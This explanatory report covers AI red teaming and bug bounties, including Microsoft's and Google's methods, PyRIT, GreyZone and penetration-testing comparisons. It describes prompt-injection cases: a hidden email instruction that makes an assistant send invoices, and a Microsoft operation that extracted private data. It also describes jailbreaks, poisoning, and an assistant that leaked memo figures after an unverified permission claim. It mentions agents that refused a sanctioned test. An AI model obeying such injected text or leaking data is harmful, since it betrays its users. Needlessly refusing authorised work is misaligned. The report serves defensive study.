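# AI red teams and bug bounty programmes in securing AI systems

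## Red teams, bug bounties and the kinds of flaw in an AI system

An AI red team is a group that attacks an AI system with its owner's permission to find flaws before real attackers do. A bug bounty programme is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report under published rules. Large AI developers such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI use both. Both come from ordinary computer security, where companies had relied on them for years before chatbots reached the public in late 2022.

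Red teaming and bug bounties are harder to apply to AI products than to older software. Some AI failures have no close counterpart in older software, and companies disagree over whether they count as security flaws. This disagreement matters in practice because a bounty programme has to state in advance what it will pay for.

### Four ways of looking for flaws

Google's 2023 report on its own AI red team traces the military term "red team" to Cold War exercises in which a blue team, representing the United States, defended against a red team representing the Soviet Union. The colours carried over into information security. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a *red team* as a group authorised to imitate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation, to show what a successful attack would do and which defences work. According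 to NIST's entry for *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, the defenders typically face the mock attackers over a significant period and in a realistic setting.

An AI red team simulates attacks on AI products. Google's team plays adversaries ranging from criminals to nation states, and *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) sets out the rules it follows. Its members may attack only systems that Google's parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages. They may not bribe or threaten anyone, they never touch real customer data, and they keep a detailed log so that the blue team can tell an exercise from a real intrusion.

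A penetration test is usually narrower than a red-team exercise. Most of the definitions under NIST's *penetration testing* entry describe assessors who try to defeat a system's security features, typically under specific constraints. They often look for several weaknesses that together give more access than any one of them would. IEEE's *Penetration Testing* distinguishes black-box tests, in which the tester starts with only the target's identity, from white-box tests, in which the tester also has source code and full documentation. In a grey-box test, which falls between the two, the tester might start with a low-privilege account. Penetration testing and red teaming overlap, but a penetration test generally looks for weaknesses in an agreed target, while a red team pursues an attacker's goal across whatever systems that requires and also checks whether the defenders notice.

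The remaining two arrangements rely on people the company did not choose. A vulnerability disclosure programme is a channel and a set of rules for reporting flaws, without payment. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the policies of 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, and note that such programmes can offer recognition and some degree of safe harbour, a promise not to take legal or account action against researchers who follow the rules. A bug bounty programme also pays researchers for reports. Its scope lists the products and kinds of flaw for which it accepts reports, and a finding outside the scope normally earns nothing.

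| | Who attacks | Access | When | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI red team | Mainly the developer's own staff | Internal systems and knowledge, within rules of engagement | In planned exercises | Salary |
| Penetration test | Hired assessors or internal security staff | Anything from the target's name to its full source code | For an agreed period | A fee or salary, whatever the result |
| Vulnerability disclosure programme | Anyone who finds a flaw | Usually that of an ordinary user | At any time | None, though sometimes public credit |
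| Bug bounty programme | Anyone, or invited researchers only | Usually that of an ordinary user | While the offer stands, or during a set campaign | A reward for each valid flaw |

The payment column matters because pay can affect which flaws people look for. A salaried red teamer can spend a month on an attack that fails and still be paid. A bounty hunter earns nothing for a failed attack, and so has good reason to look for flaws that can be found with a customer's access and proved in a short written report.

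### The layers of an AI product

Flaws can arise in different parts of an AI system, such as an email assistant that reads a user's mailbox, summarises new messages, and drafts and sends replies. The user sees one product, but it has several layers.

The model at the centre of the system is a large language model (LLM). Its behaviour comes from training on vast quantities of text, and no programmer wrote out the rules it follows. Given some text, it calculates which tokens (words or parts of words) are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. On its own, it cannot open a mailbox or send anything.

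The application around the model supplies those powers. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the application fetches the messages and combines them with the developer's standing instructions and the user's request into a single text, the prompt, which it sends to the model. If the model's output includes a call to a tool, such as "search the mailbox" or "send this message", the application carries it out and returns the result to the model for the next step.

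Some of the servers beneath the application hold accounts, stored conversations and the keys that let the assistant into people's mailboxes. Others belong to the training systems and hold the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced. A competitor might want to steal the weights.

Finally, every layer contains parts the developer did not make: packages of other people's code and, in many products, downloaded model files. In some formats, a model file can carry code that runs when a program loads it. In a 2023 article from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring include protection against such untrusted code among the everyday precautions that discussions of AI tend to overlook.

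Different companies may own these layers. The firm that sells the assistant may rent its model from another firm, which serves the same model to thousands of other customers. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common system of flaw reporting, gives the example of Anthropic's model Claude, which people reach through a website, a programming interface, and other companies' products such as the code editor Cursor. Someone who sees the email assistant misbehave may not be able to tell whose layer is at fault.

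### Three kinds of flaw

Imagine now that three people report flaws in the assistant.

One of them has found a way to phrase a request so that the assistant writes a threatening letter, even though its developer trained the model to refuse such requests. This is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model break its own content rules, usually in the attacker's own session. It is a model-behaviour flaw, a flaw in what the model itself does. Any harm comes later, from what the person does with the letter, because no mail has leaked and no other customer's account is affected.

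An attacker sends the user of an AI email assistant an email that contains hidden instructions. When the user asks for a summary, the application includes that email in the prompt, and the model follows the hidden instructions. It calls the "send" tool, and the application forwards the user's recent invoices to a stranger. Security specialists use the term indirect prompt injection for attacks like this, in which instructions hidden in material a model reads make it act against its user. The attacker doesn't need access to the AI system, only a way to get text into the material it reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a job applicant who hides text in a CV that tells the screening system to approve it.

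The email attack exploits an integration flaw, which arises because software gives a model data or powers and then trusts its output. The application gave the model the stranger's text, the private invoices and the ability to send mail. Fabian and Rosenblatt report that the vast majority of AI security issues appear only once a developer has built a model into a product and given it the ability to act. They add that attackers have little interest in an isolated model, apart from stealing its weights.

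The last person typed nothing to the assistant but found the database of stored conversations, which an engineer had left open to the internet without a password. This is a conventional flaw, an ordinary software or configuration error in an AI product or in the systems that run it. The same mistake could expose an online shop's customer list. Conventional flaws can also give an attacker control of the model's answers. Lai and Spring observe that someone who wants to change a model's output can either craft a deceptive input or break into the underlying system.

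These three categories are this report's own, not an industry standard. The term "AI-specific flaw" covers both model-behaviour and integration flaws. Piao and colleagues instead separate flaws that vendors define by the security goal violated, such as unauthorised access to data, from attacks on models and from problems with features, such as harmful or false output. They class both jailbreaks and prompt injection as attacks on models. There is a case for this, since both exploit the way a model handles text, but they differ in who is harmed and who can limit the damage. The maker of an email assistant, for example, cannot retrain a rented model but can withhold the "send" tool while the model reads mail from strangers. David C recommends a general rule that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party.

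One attack can also combine different kinds of flaw. Piao and colleagues cite a flaw, since patched by Cursor, in which a prompt injection led the editor's AI agent to run arbitrary code, which conventional attackers have always sought to do. The conventional attack can also come first. Google's conventional red team sometimes breaks into an internal system so that the AI red team can attack from a position it could not otherwise reach.

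### Are AI flaws special?

Security specialists disagree about how much AI-specific flaws differ from the flaws they already know. Those who think the difference is fundamental point to how models are made, because there may be no faulty line of code to find and correct. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes a machine-learning model, which makes its vulnerabilities harder to identify precisely, though they can be easy to exploit.

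David C develops the point by comparison with SQL injection, a decades-old attack on websites that use databases. A carelessly built site inserts visitors' text directly into a database command, so a visitor who types a fragment of a command can make the database execute it. Any site can remove the cause by using parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database can never interpret the text as an instruction.

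The same remedy does not work for prompt injection, despite the similarity, because an LLM receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, with no enforced boundary between them. Developers can label the email as data or train the model to give priority to their own instructions. These measures make a successful attack less likely but do not rule it out. Blocking known phrases is less effective, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that designers should treat an LLM as "inherently confusable" and restrict what it can do.

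Fabian and Rosenblatt compare attacks on AI to social engineering, the manipulation of people, because the attacker probes for the point at which a model starts to behave incorrectly. A conventional exploit usually works every time under the same conditions, but an identical input to an AI model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. This also makes flaws harder to assess, so testers measure an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack works. A low rate after a repair is evidence of improvement, but a few failed attempts cannot show that the flaw has gone.

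The opposing view is that the mechanism matters less than the result. If a command leaks private data, the system has a vulnerability, whether that system is a database or a language model. Lai and Spring take a broadly similar position when they call AI "a type of software system" and urge its engineers to begin with existing security practice. They concede that this leaves some problems unsolved, such as inputs that hide an object from a security camera's software, and that these differ in practice from older failures of input checking. But they argue that AI-specific problems matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure.

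In a comparison especially relevant to jailbreaks, Piao and colleagues point out that nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the grammar of an abusive letter. On this view, the expectation that a product should prevent its own users from doing harm is new with AI, and a failure to meet it is not obviously a security breach.

The disagreement depends largely on what "patching" means. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak. This is compatible with David C's pessimism if the fix stops one technique but leaves the underlying weakness in place. Makers of conventional software also repair one flaw at a time in systems too complex to make fully secure. The contrast with AI is strongest for classes of flaw like SQL injection, where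 engineers found a way to fix the root cause. The two camps are also partly answering different questions, one about how to repair a flaw and the other about whether it counts as a flaw.

A bounty programme has to answer both questions before it can pay anyone, and it would treat the three reports on the email assistant very differently. The exposed database is the easy case because it violates a recognised security property and the company can fix it the same day. An ordinary security bounty would normally cover it if the server were in scope.

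The hidden instruction qualifies for a bounty because of its outcome, even though the underlying flaw may have no complete fix. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty, separate from its existing security bounty. The new programme accepts cases in which a third party's text hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak sensitive information, provided the attack works at least half the time. This threshold keeps the staff who check reports from investigating flukes, but it also excludes some dangerous attacks. An email that works against one assistant in twenty would not qualify, although a criminal who sent it to a thousand users could expect about fifty successes.

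Companies differ on whether their bounties cover jailbreaks. An earlier version of OpenAI's bounty rules excluded model safety issues because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The 2026 programme still excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI runs private campaigns on selected harms, such as biological risks. SecurityWeek reported in October 2025 that Google had likewise told researchers a reward programme was the wrong format for content-related issues. Part of the obstacle is administrative, because a programme that pays for each flaw must be able to rate its impact and recognise duplicates. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* mentions plans to fund selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to do both. Anthropic, by contrast, has expanded its bounty to cover attacks on its models' safeguards, on the view, as Piao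 and colleagues put it, that safeguards will improve with time and attention. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the NCSC and the UK's AI Security Institute have since given this approach qualified support, saying that such bounties could be useful in the way that vulnerability disclosure is for ordinary software.

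## How an AI red team tests a system

A red team can start with a harm that its employer wants to avoid and look for any way to cause it, whereas a bounty programme needs a list of the flaws it will pay for. One of the most detailed published accounts of AI red teaming comes from Microsoft, which set up its AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024.

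Some of those products were models that customers use directly through a cloud service, and others were systems, such as copilots and plugins, that connect a model to other software. In 2021 the team concentrated on application security. It later looked increasingly for harmful content, but kept looking for ways to steal data, obtain credentials or run code on a server. The exact totals are uncertain, because *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same team, puts the number of operations at more than 100.

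The team draws eight lessons from this work. Testers should begin by finding out what a system can do and where people will use it. They do not need advanced mathematics to break it. Red teaming differs from running a standard safety test. Automation lets a team run more tests, but human judgement remains essential. Harmful content is common and hard to measure. Language models make existing security risks worse and add new ones, and securing them is never finished.

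### From the target to the attack

An operation begins with the product's owners and the red team discussing the system and the owners' concerns about it. They need to agree on a precise target and a list of permitted actions. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) suggests asking at this stage which version of the model the team will attack, which safeguards are already in place, how much time and computing power the testers have, and what result would count as success. Google's rules keep its testers away from real customer data, so they create synthetic accounts to attack.

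The team then decides what kind of attacker to imitate. According to Fabian and Rosenblatt, Google's testers define an attacker's abilities and goals, then work out how that attacker would proceed. They use threat intelligence and recent research to separate practical attacks from those still too theoretical. Microsoft's team works backwards from the possible damage because it finds this produces more useful results than starting from a technique.

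Microsoft records these scenarios in an ontology, a fixed set of categories with defined relations between them. The *system* is the model or application under test. The *actor* is the person the team imitates, such as a criminal or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. *Tactics, techniques and procedures* describe the attack, from broad stages such as reconnaissance down to the exact steps that reproduce it. The *weakness* is the flaw that makes the attack possible, and the *impact* is the resulting damage. Where possible, the team labels tactics and techniques with entries from two public catalogues, MITRE ATT&CK for conventional attacks and MITRE ATLAS for attacks on AI.

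Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate the ontology with a hidden-instruction attack on an email assistant. The actor is a scammer, and the weakness is the model's difficulty telling instructions from data. The assistant then shows its user a malicious link, and the impact depends on what that link does. It might install malware or steal data.

After choosing a scenario, the team maps what the system can reach and lists the routes between things an attacker controls and things worth protecting. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a set of scenarios for evaluating automated red-teaming tools, describes a coding agent that answers requests in a private software repository. Collaborators choose what the agent reads and can see its replies, while the agent can read secret keys on the machine where it runs. A collaborator could therefore try to write a comment that makes the agent read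 a key and post it in the discussion thread.

Testers also use the map to decide what to leave out. A large model may be able to read instructions in base64, an encoding that turns data into letters, digits and a few symbols, but testing a small model for such attacks would waste time if it can't read the encoding. The setting also matters, because the same model poses much more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write fiction.

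*Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) lists six types of attack that Google considers realistic, and the company's 2026 account repeats the list unchanged. The examples below are Fabian and Crisp's.

| Type of attack | Example | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attack | White text in a phishing email, invisible to the reader, tells an AI filter to classify the email as legitimate | The ability to send an email |
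| Training data extraction | Someone types the start of a sentence about a colleague, and a model trained on private email completes it | Ordinary use of the product |
| Backdooring the model | A student retrains an essay-grading model to give the best mark to any essay with a chosen word in it | Write access to the model |
| Adversarial example | Carefully designed noise in a photo makes a website mistake the person for a celebrity | A copy of the model or of a similar one |
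| Data poisoning | Someone buys expired web domains and fills them with praise for a politician, so that a future model learns from it | Control of a small part of the training data |
| Exfiltration | An intruder deceives an engineer, gets into the company's network and copies the model file | A foothold in the network |

Fabian and Crisp cite research suggesting that an attacker who controls 0.01% of a training set can poison a model. Outsiders could attempt some attacks with a customer's access, but a company is unlikely to let them alter its model files or training data. An internal team can rehearse attacks that require such changes under supervision.

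### From the finding to the retest

Testers record each attempt, successful or not. At Google, the red team and the defenders compare the attack log with what the defenders noticed. An exercise can therefore reveal a gap in detection as well as a flaw in a product, and it lets incident responders practise. Microsoft's open-source tool PyRIT saves every exchange automatically. If testers encode a prompt before sending it, PyRIT also keeps the original wording so that the record stays readable.

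Testers also need to record how often an attack worked. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand.

The team then ranks its findings so that the most serious get attention first. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft find this fairly straightforward for conventional security flaws, which testers can usually reproduce and explain. Harmful content is harder to rank because one bad answer does not show how likely similar prompts are to produce another, or why the model gave it. People also disagree about what counts as harmful, so testers need a detailed policy to judge against. The Microsoft team also considers it probably worse when an ordinary user receives harmful content by accident than when someone deliberately extracts the same content.

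The red team then reports its findings to people who can act on them. Google's team writes them up as attack narratives for the relevant product and security teams. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes.

After a fix, the testers attack the system again. Lopez Munoz and colleagues describe how Microsoft repeated this "break-fix" cycle before it released its Phi-3 models. The red team spent six weeks preparing material and testing candidate models across 15 categories of harm. It imitated a low-skilled attacker, who simply asks for harmful content, and an intermediate one, who uses encodings, translations or published jailbreaks. In response, the developers gave the models further safety training. After several rounds, harmful output had fallen markedly in every category.

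The testers in that study wrote their prompts to provoke harmful content, so the percentages do not show how often ordinary users would encounter it. The improvement may also be overstated if later rounds reused prompts that had guided the training. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a repair can create new risks. Fabian and Crisp recommend that a team retest systems whenever it develops a new technique.

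### Two operations at Microsoft

In one Microsoft operation, testers exploited a serious integration flaw in several steps. The target was an application, which the paper does not name, with internal functions written in Python. The testers first got the model to reveal these functions by using prompt injections in a low-resource language, one with relatively little text for a model to learn from. They then used indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft calls a cross-prompt injection attack, to make the model write a script to run the functions. Finally, they executed the script and extracted private user data.

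The names of a few internal functions would have been a minor finding by themselves. They mattered because the testers could turn the model's output into running code with access to private data. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this danger, which came from what the application allowed the output to do.

Bullwinkel and colleagues do not say how the product team repaired this application. In general, they advise combining software controls, such as cleaning untrusted input, with training that teaches a model which instructions take priority. Like David C, they do not expect a complete fix, and they advise designers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output, including any private information it has received.

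The conventional flaw was in an application that used generative AI to process video. The application relied on an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common open-source program for handling audio and video. The testers scanned the services that the application used and prepared a malicious playlist file, a type of file that normally tells a video program where to find the pieces of a video. They sent it to the service and watched the responses for details of internal resources.

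This flaw, called server-side request forgery, lets an attacker who cannot reach an internal system directly get a server to make the request instead. In this case, an attacker could have used a video upload to reach internal resources and gain greater privileges. The application's developers fixed the flaw by installing a secure version of FFmpeg. They also moved the program into an isolated environment without access to network resources, which would limit the damage from a similar flaw in future. The AI model played no part in the attack, so a team that tested only the model's answers would have missed the problem.

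### Are simple attacks enough?

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based attacks, and sometimes better. A gradient-based attack uses a model's internal values to calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, then adjusts the input step by step to bring the output closer to what the attacker wants. It needs a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial products do not provide.

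In the team's own example, a model that accepts both images and text usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activity, but often complied when the testers placed the instructions on an image. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of 100 web pages that appeared to have evaded an AI phishing detector. The pages' creators had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo.

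This evidence is limited because Microsoft's staff carried out the operations, chose which to describe and judged the results themselves. They also give no success rates comparing simple and gradient-based attacks on the same products.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study from outside Microsoft, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence instead of relying on fixed lists of known attacks. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

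Two of the defences try to stop prompt injection by changing the prompt. One marks the text that the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but an automated search that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The human participants found 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on the other. They succeeded in every scenario in the competition, while the fixed attack succeeded in none.

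These results support Microsoft's view of gradients. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend other methods, although one of their own gradient-based attacks succeeded 96% of the time against a jailbreak defence. The results also show that a collection of simple, well-known attacks is not enough to test a defended system. An attack that needs no advanced mathematics can still require skill and many attempts, as Microsoft's operation against the Python application did.

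Nasr and colleagues tested whether anyone could defeat each defence. They assumed large computing budgets and picked the attack they thought most likely to work, so their success rates do not show how often a typical criminal would succeed.

### How an automated attack works

Microsoft's red team developed PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, because the company had more products than its testers could examine by hand. For attacks that take several messages, PyRIT connects an attacker model, a target and a scorer.

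A tester gives the attacker model a goal, and the model writes a first message. PyRIT can then translate, rephrase or encode the message before sending it to the target. The scorer, which is often another language model, checks whether the target's reply achieves the goal. If the reply doesn't, the attacker model uses the conversation so far to write another message. The loop stops when the scorer reports a success or the conversation reaches a set length, which was five or eight turns in the Phi-3 tests. Testers can also use PyRIT for indirect prompt injection, by having it send an email or add text to a web page for the target to read later.

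Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated the loop on Gandalf, an online game in which a chatbot guards a password at ten levels of increasing difficulty. They report that PyRIT, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the attacker model, extracted the passwords for the first four levels.

The conversations in their paper suggest that the scorer made mistakes. In one, the password is COCOLOCO, but the chatbot replies with COLOLOCO and the scorer reports a success, though the different spelling may be a misprint in the paper. In another, the scorer accepts a list of the different letters in POTENTIAL, although the chatbot never gives the word. In a third, it accepts WAVELENGTH with an E missing. A person could easily guess the last two passwords, so the errors matter little in a game. But the scorer apparently checked only whether a reply seemed to reveal a password, and had no way to check whether it was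 the right one.

Similar errors could be more serious in tests of AI agents. An agent may claim to have sent a confidential file when it has not, or send the file without mentioning it. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that language models are less reliable at scoring answers in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where Microsoft has needed human experts. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of open-source scanning tools by Brokman and colleagues, which found problems with how reliably the tools recognised successful attacks.

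*GreyZone* contains 46 attack scenarios in ten open-source applications. For each scenario, a program independent of the red-teaming tool checks what actually happened. In one shopping scenario, it searches outgoing email for real entries from the customer's records.

Zhou and colleagues have connected four red-teaming tools, including PyRIT, to these scenarios, but their first results come from only two runs with a tool called Promptfoo. In one run, Promptfoo sent the coding agent ten messages to try to get a secret key. The agent kept refusing and never revealed the key. In the other, an office assistant at first refused to pass on figures from a confidential memo, and a test that stopped there would have recorded it as safe. Promptfoo's fourth message claimed that a manager had given permission, and the assistant accepted this without checking. After the fifth message, it got the figures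 from a second agent and posted them in a group chat.

Promptfoo found no weakness in its run against the coding agent, but this does not prove that the agent is secure. The agent may have been able to resist any attacker, or Promptfoo may not have been good enough to find its weakness. Two runs are too few to show how often such tools fail, and Zhou and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

### AI agents and human testers

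In PyRIT's loop, people still choose the goal, the target and the scoring method. Newer systems give more of this work to AI agents. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a system that runs attacks, classifies their severity and prepares the evidence. In its subtitle, the paper claims a reduction "from weeks to hours", but the system's own builders conducted the case study behind this claim, on Meta's Llama Scout model. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) presents a tool that stores what it learns from earlier prompt injections and uses it to improve later ones.

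AI developers already use automated attackers. According to *Agent Against Agent*, Anthropic routinely measures how well its agentic models resist prompt injection before it deploys them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), citing Anthropic, reports that Shade, an attacker Gray Swan AI developed through machine learning, has been used to evaluate leading models. Repeated measurement makes it easier to compare one model with the next, but it is narrower than Google's exercises, which cover an entire product and the systems around it.

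The most direct comparison of AI agents and professionals comes from conventional security. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), ten professionals and several AI agents looked for flaws in a university network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours. The researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted. It used a supervising agent to direct other agents and a separate component to check findings before submission.

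The researchers scored each valid finding on its severity and technical difficulty. The better of two ARTEMIS configurations came second overall, with 95.2 points against 111.4 for the best professional. Nine of its 11 findings were valid, compared with six of the other configuration's 11. Eight of the ten professionals made no invalid submissions. Some ARTEMIS configurations cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional tester, though the saving shrinks if someone has to spend time rejecting false reports.

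ARTEMIS also had difficulty with graphical interfaces. Two other agent systems refused the task, and most of the rest scored below nearly all the professionals. Some of these used the same underlying models as ARTEMIS, so the way developers organise an agent's work made a large difference. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may well do better. The target was an ordinary computer network, so the results may not apply to AI products, where a tester often has to judge whether a model's answer is harmful.

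*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) examines how human testers and agents differ through the instructions they receive. It finds that human testers usually work through simple interfaces but can use judgement to turn a general context into an attack. Agents can work with any interface but need detailed descriptions of the methods to use. People also tend to evaluate results after an attack, whereas an agent uses the evaluation to choose its next move. A faulty scorer can therefore misdirect an agent during a test, as well as spoil the final report.

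### The lack of a common standard

Developers and researchers describe nearly all the activities in this section as red teaming, though the activities differ greatly. This is the main criticism made by Feffer and colleagues, who examined six published exercises and 104 research papers and found no agreement on what red teaming is, what it should cover or how a team should report it. They warn that using red teaming as an answer to every AI safety concern "verges on security theater", a display that reassures people without making them much safer.

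The exercises in the study varied widely in depth. Some crowdworkers had 30 to 50 minutes for a task, while two developers described six or seven months of testing before release. People with little time sometimes returned to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and left harder areas unexplored. Specific examples of harmful behaviour were published for only half of the exercises. The full cost was not reported for any of them, and none led the developer to withhold a model. Developers often described their fixes in too little detail for outsiders to judge whether they worked.

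The research papers also covered different kinds of risk. Feffer and colleagues counted 69 that dealt only with risks whose definition or seriousness is disputed, such as hate speech, and 19 that dealt only with risks they consider unacceptable in any setting, such as leaks of private information. A company could therefore truthfully say that it had red-teamed a product even if it had not tested whether an attacker could steal users' data.

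Later research has found a similar problem with automated testing. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that some methods take their attacks from unpublished collections or adapt them to a particular target, so nobody can compare the methods' coverage.

In all six exercises, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, so Feffer and colleagues do not dismiss it as useless. Its ability to find such behaviour is also the best argument against standardising it too tightly. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that standard safety tests measure known kinds of harm, while a red team can look for new ones. Red teams would lose some of that ability if they all had to follow the same script.

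Some companies have tried to clarify what they mean by "red teaming". Fabian and Crisp reserve the term for simulations in which testers pursue an attacker's goal from start to finish. They use "adversarial testing" for narrower work, such as searching for prompts that produce bad answers, which they expect a product's own engineers to do. Bullwinkel and colleagues agree that organisations need a clearer way to communicate their methods and findings. They offer their ontology as a step towards one, but warn that any single framework can be too restrictive and encourage other teams to take only the parts they need.

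A common standard for reporting would restrict testers less than a common standard for attacks. Teams could still choose their methods, but they would say which version they tested, how long they spent and what they left out. Microsoft's paper explains how its team models and carries out attacks, but it does not name the products in its five case studies, and it does not report what the operations cost or how many of the flaws Microsoft fixed. Feffer and colleagues accept that developers may have reason to keep examples of harmful behaviour private, since publishing them could help attackers. They see much less risk in publishing costs, and they want reports to identify any important areas that a team knows it has not tested.

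## Who works on AI red teams

Companies bring together security specialists, machine-learning researchers, software engineers and people who know a particular kind of harm well, because the work takes different skills. Microsoft's AI red team, for example, has found an outdated copy of FFmpeg and judged how an image generator portrays men and women, and few individuals could do both.

### What each skill contributes

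Microsoft recently advertised a job on its AI red team with a typical US base salary of $102,100 to $202,200 a year. The preferred qualifications include penetration-testing certificates and bug bounty experience, both from offensive security, the trade of breaking into systems with the owner's permission. Microsoft does not require knowledge of generative AI, but prefers candidates who have tested agents. Fabian and Rosenblatt at Google likewise rate the ability to think like an attacker above a detailed understanding of AI.

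Knowledge of machine learning matters more when an attack depends on how the model works internally. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed red teamers in China. One used optimisation algorithms to generate prompts when he had full access to a model, and other methods when he did not. Microsoft's red team also has its own researchers. The company's job notice *AI Security Researcher II* describes a post studying how agents fail when they use tools or work together.

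Software engineers build the tools that let a small team test many products, and their share of the work may grow. In *The Evolving Role of the Red Team in the Era of Agentic Security*, Fabian (2026) urges red teams to build AI agents that imitate the ones he expects criminals to use. He suggests automating one stage of an ordinary exercise at a time, such as reconnaissance, then connecting the stages under a program that runs the whole attack. Defenders could then test whether they can react before such an agent reaches its goal.

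Subject experts judge answers that a security specialist cannot. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's team, writes in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team* that the team includes experts in bioweapons, neuroscience and social psychology, and that its members are fluent in 17 languages. Besides translating, the linguists are meant to help the tests reflect what people in different political and cultural settings consider harmful. Other testers deal with child safety, including one quoted in *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) whose job was to generate and assess material about child endangerment, among other subjects.

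Expertise in a field does not always carry over to AI products. An engineer who worked on a therapy chatbot told Ren and colleagues that psychologists had helped train and test it. The psychologists' standard questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when the questions came from an AI. The developers had to shorten the questionnaires because distressed users lost patience.

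### The teams at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018 out of earlier red-team projects. At first, the team looked mainly for conventional security flaws and for inputs that could make older machine-learning models give wrong results. Siva Kumar recalls that when the team got early access to GPT-4 in 2022, its tools, procedures and list of known failures no longer worked, and it essentially had to start again.

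Microsoft's AI red team is part of the company's security organisation, according to a Microsoft job notice. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the team works with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI to define the categories of harmful content it tests for. Siva Kumar said in a Microsoft feature by Susanna Ray that the company sees security, responsible AI and AI safety as "different facets of the same coin".

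Google divides the work among more teams. Brunner, Fabian and colleagues call this a "team of teams" approach in *AI red teaming tradecraft*, their slides for the DEF CON hacking conference. Google announced a dedicated AI Red Team in 2023, when its general red team was already more than a decade old. Fabian led the security, privacy and machine-learning red teams, while Mikel Rodriguez led a separate red and blue team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Google's Trust and Safety staff run their own tests for abusive content.

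Microsoft's arrangement should make it easier to follow an attack that leads from one kind of harm to another. Siva Kumar notes that a jailbreak can help someone delete database tables as well as obtain forbidden text. Google's specialists have to pass such discoveries between teams, and its AI Red Team regularly draws on the work of Trust and Safety and DeepMind.

Neither company gives a headcount or a budget in these accounts. Siva Kumar writes that 95% of Microsoft's team speaks more than one language, which would only be possible with about 20 or more people. The team's 2025 paper has 26 authors, but some of them may work elsewhere in the company. The Chinese organisations in Ren and colleagues' study mostly had small teams. Of the 13 interviewees who gave a team size, ten worked in teams of ten or fewer, and the largest team had 50 members.

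### Employees, contractors and outside experts

Developers can also spread the work beyond a central team. Each arrangement involves a different compromise between access, speed and independence.

| Who tests | Access | Speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central red team | Internal systems and unreleased products | Has to divide its time among many products | Separate from the product group, but has the same employer |
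| Testers in the product group | Daily contact with the developers and their code | Can test throughout development | Weak, because their managers also answer for the launch |
| Contracted firm | Whatever the contract allows | Can add testers for a few weeks at a time | Separate employer, but the client pays |
| Network of outside experts | Usually the product, for a limited time | The company has to find and brief them | They have careers elsewhere, but the company chooses them |
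| Government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute | Whatever the developer agrees to or the law requires | Depends on how early access begins | No stake in sales, but may need the developer's cooperation |

A large company can use several of these at once. Microsoft's job advert *AI Penetration Tester*, for instance, is for a post in a separate internal group that also attacks the company's AI systems.

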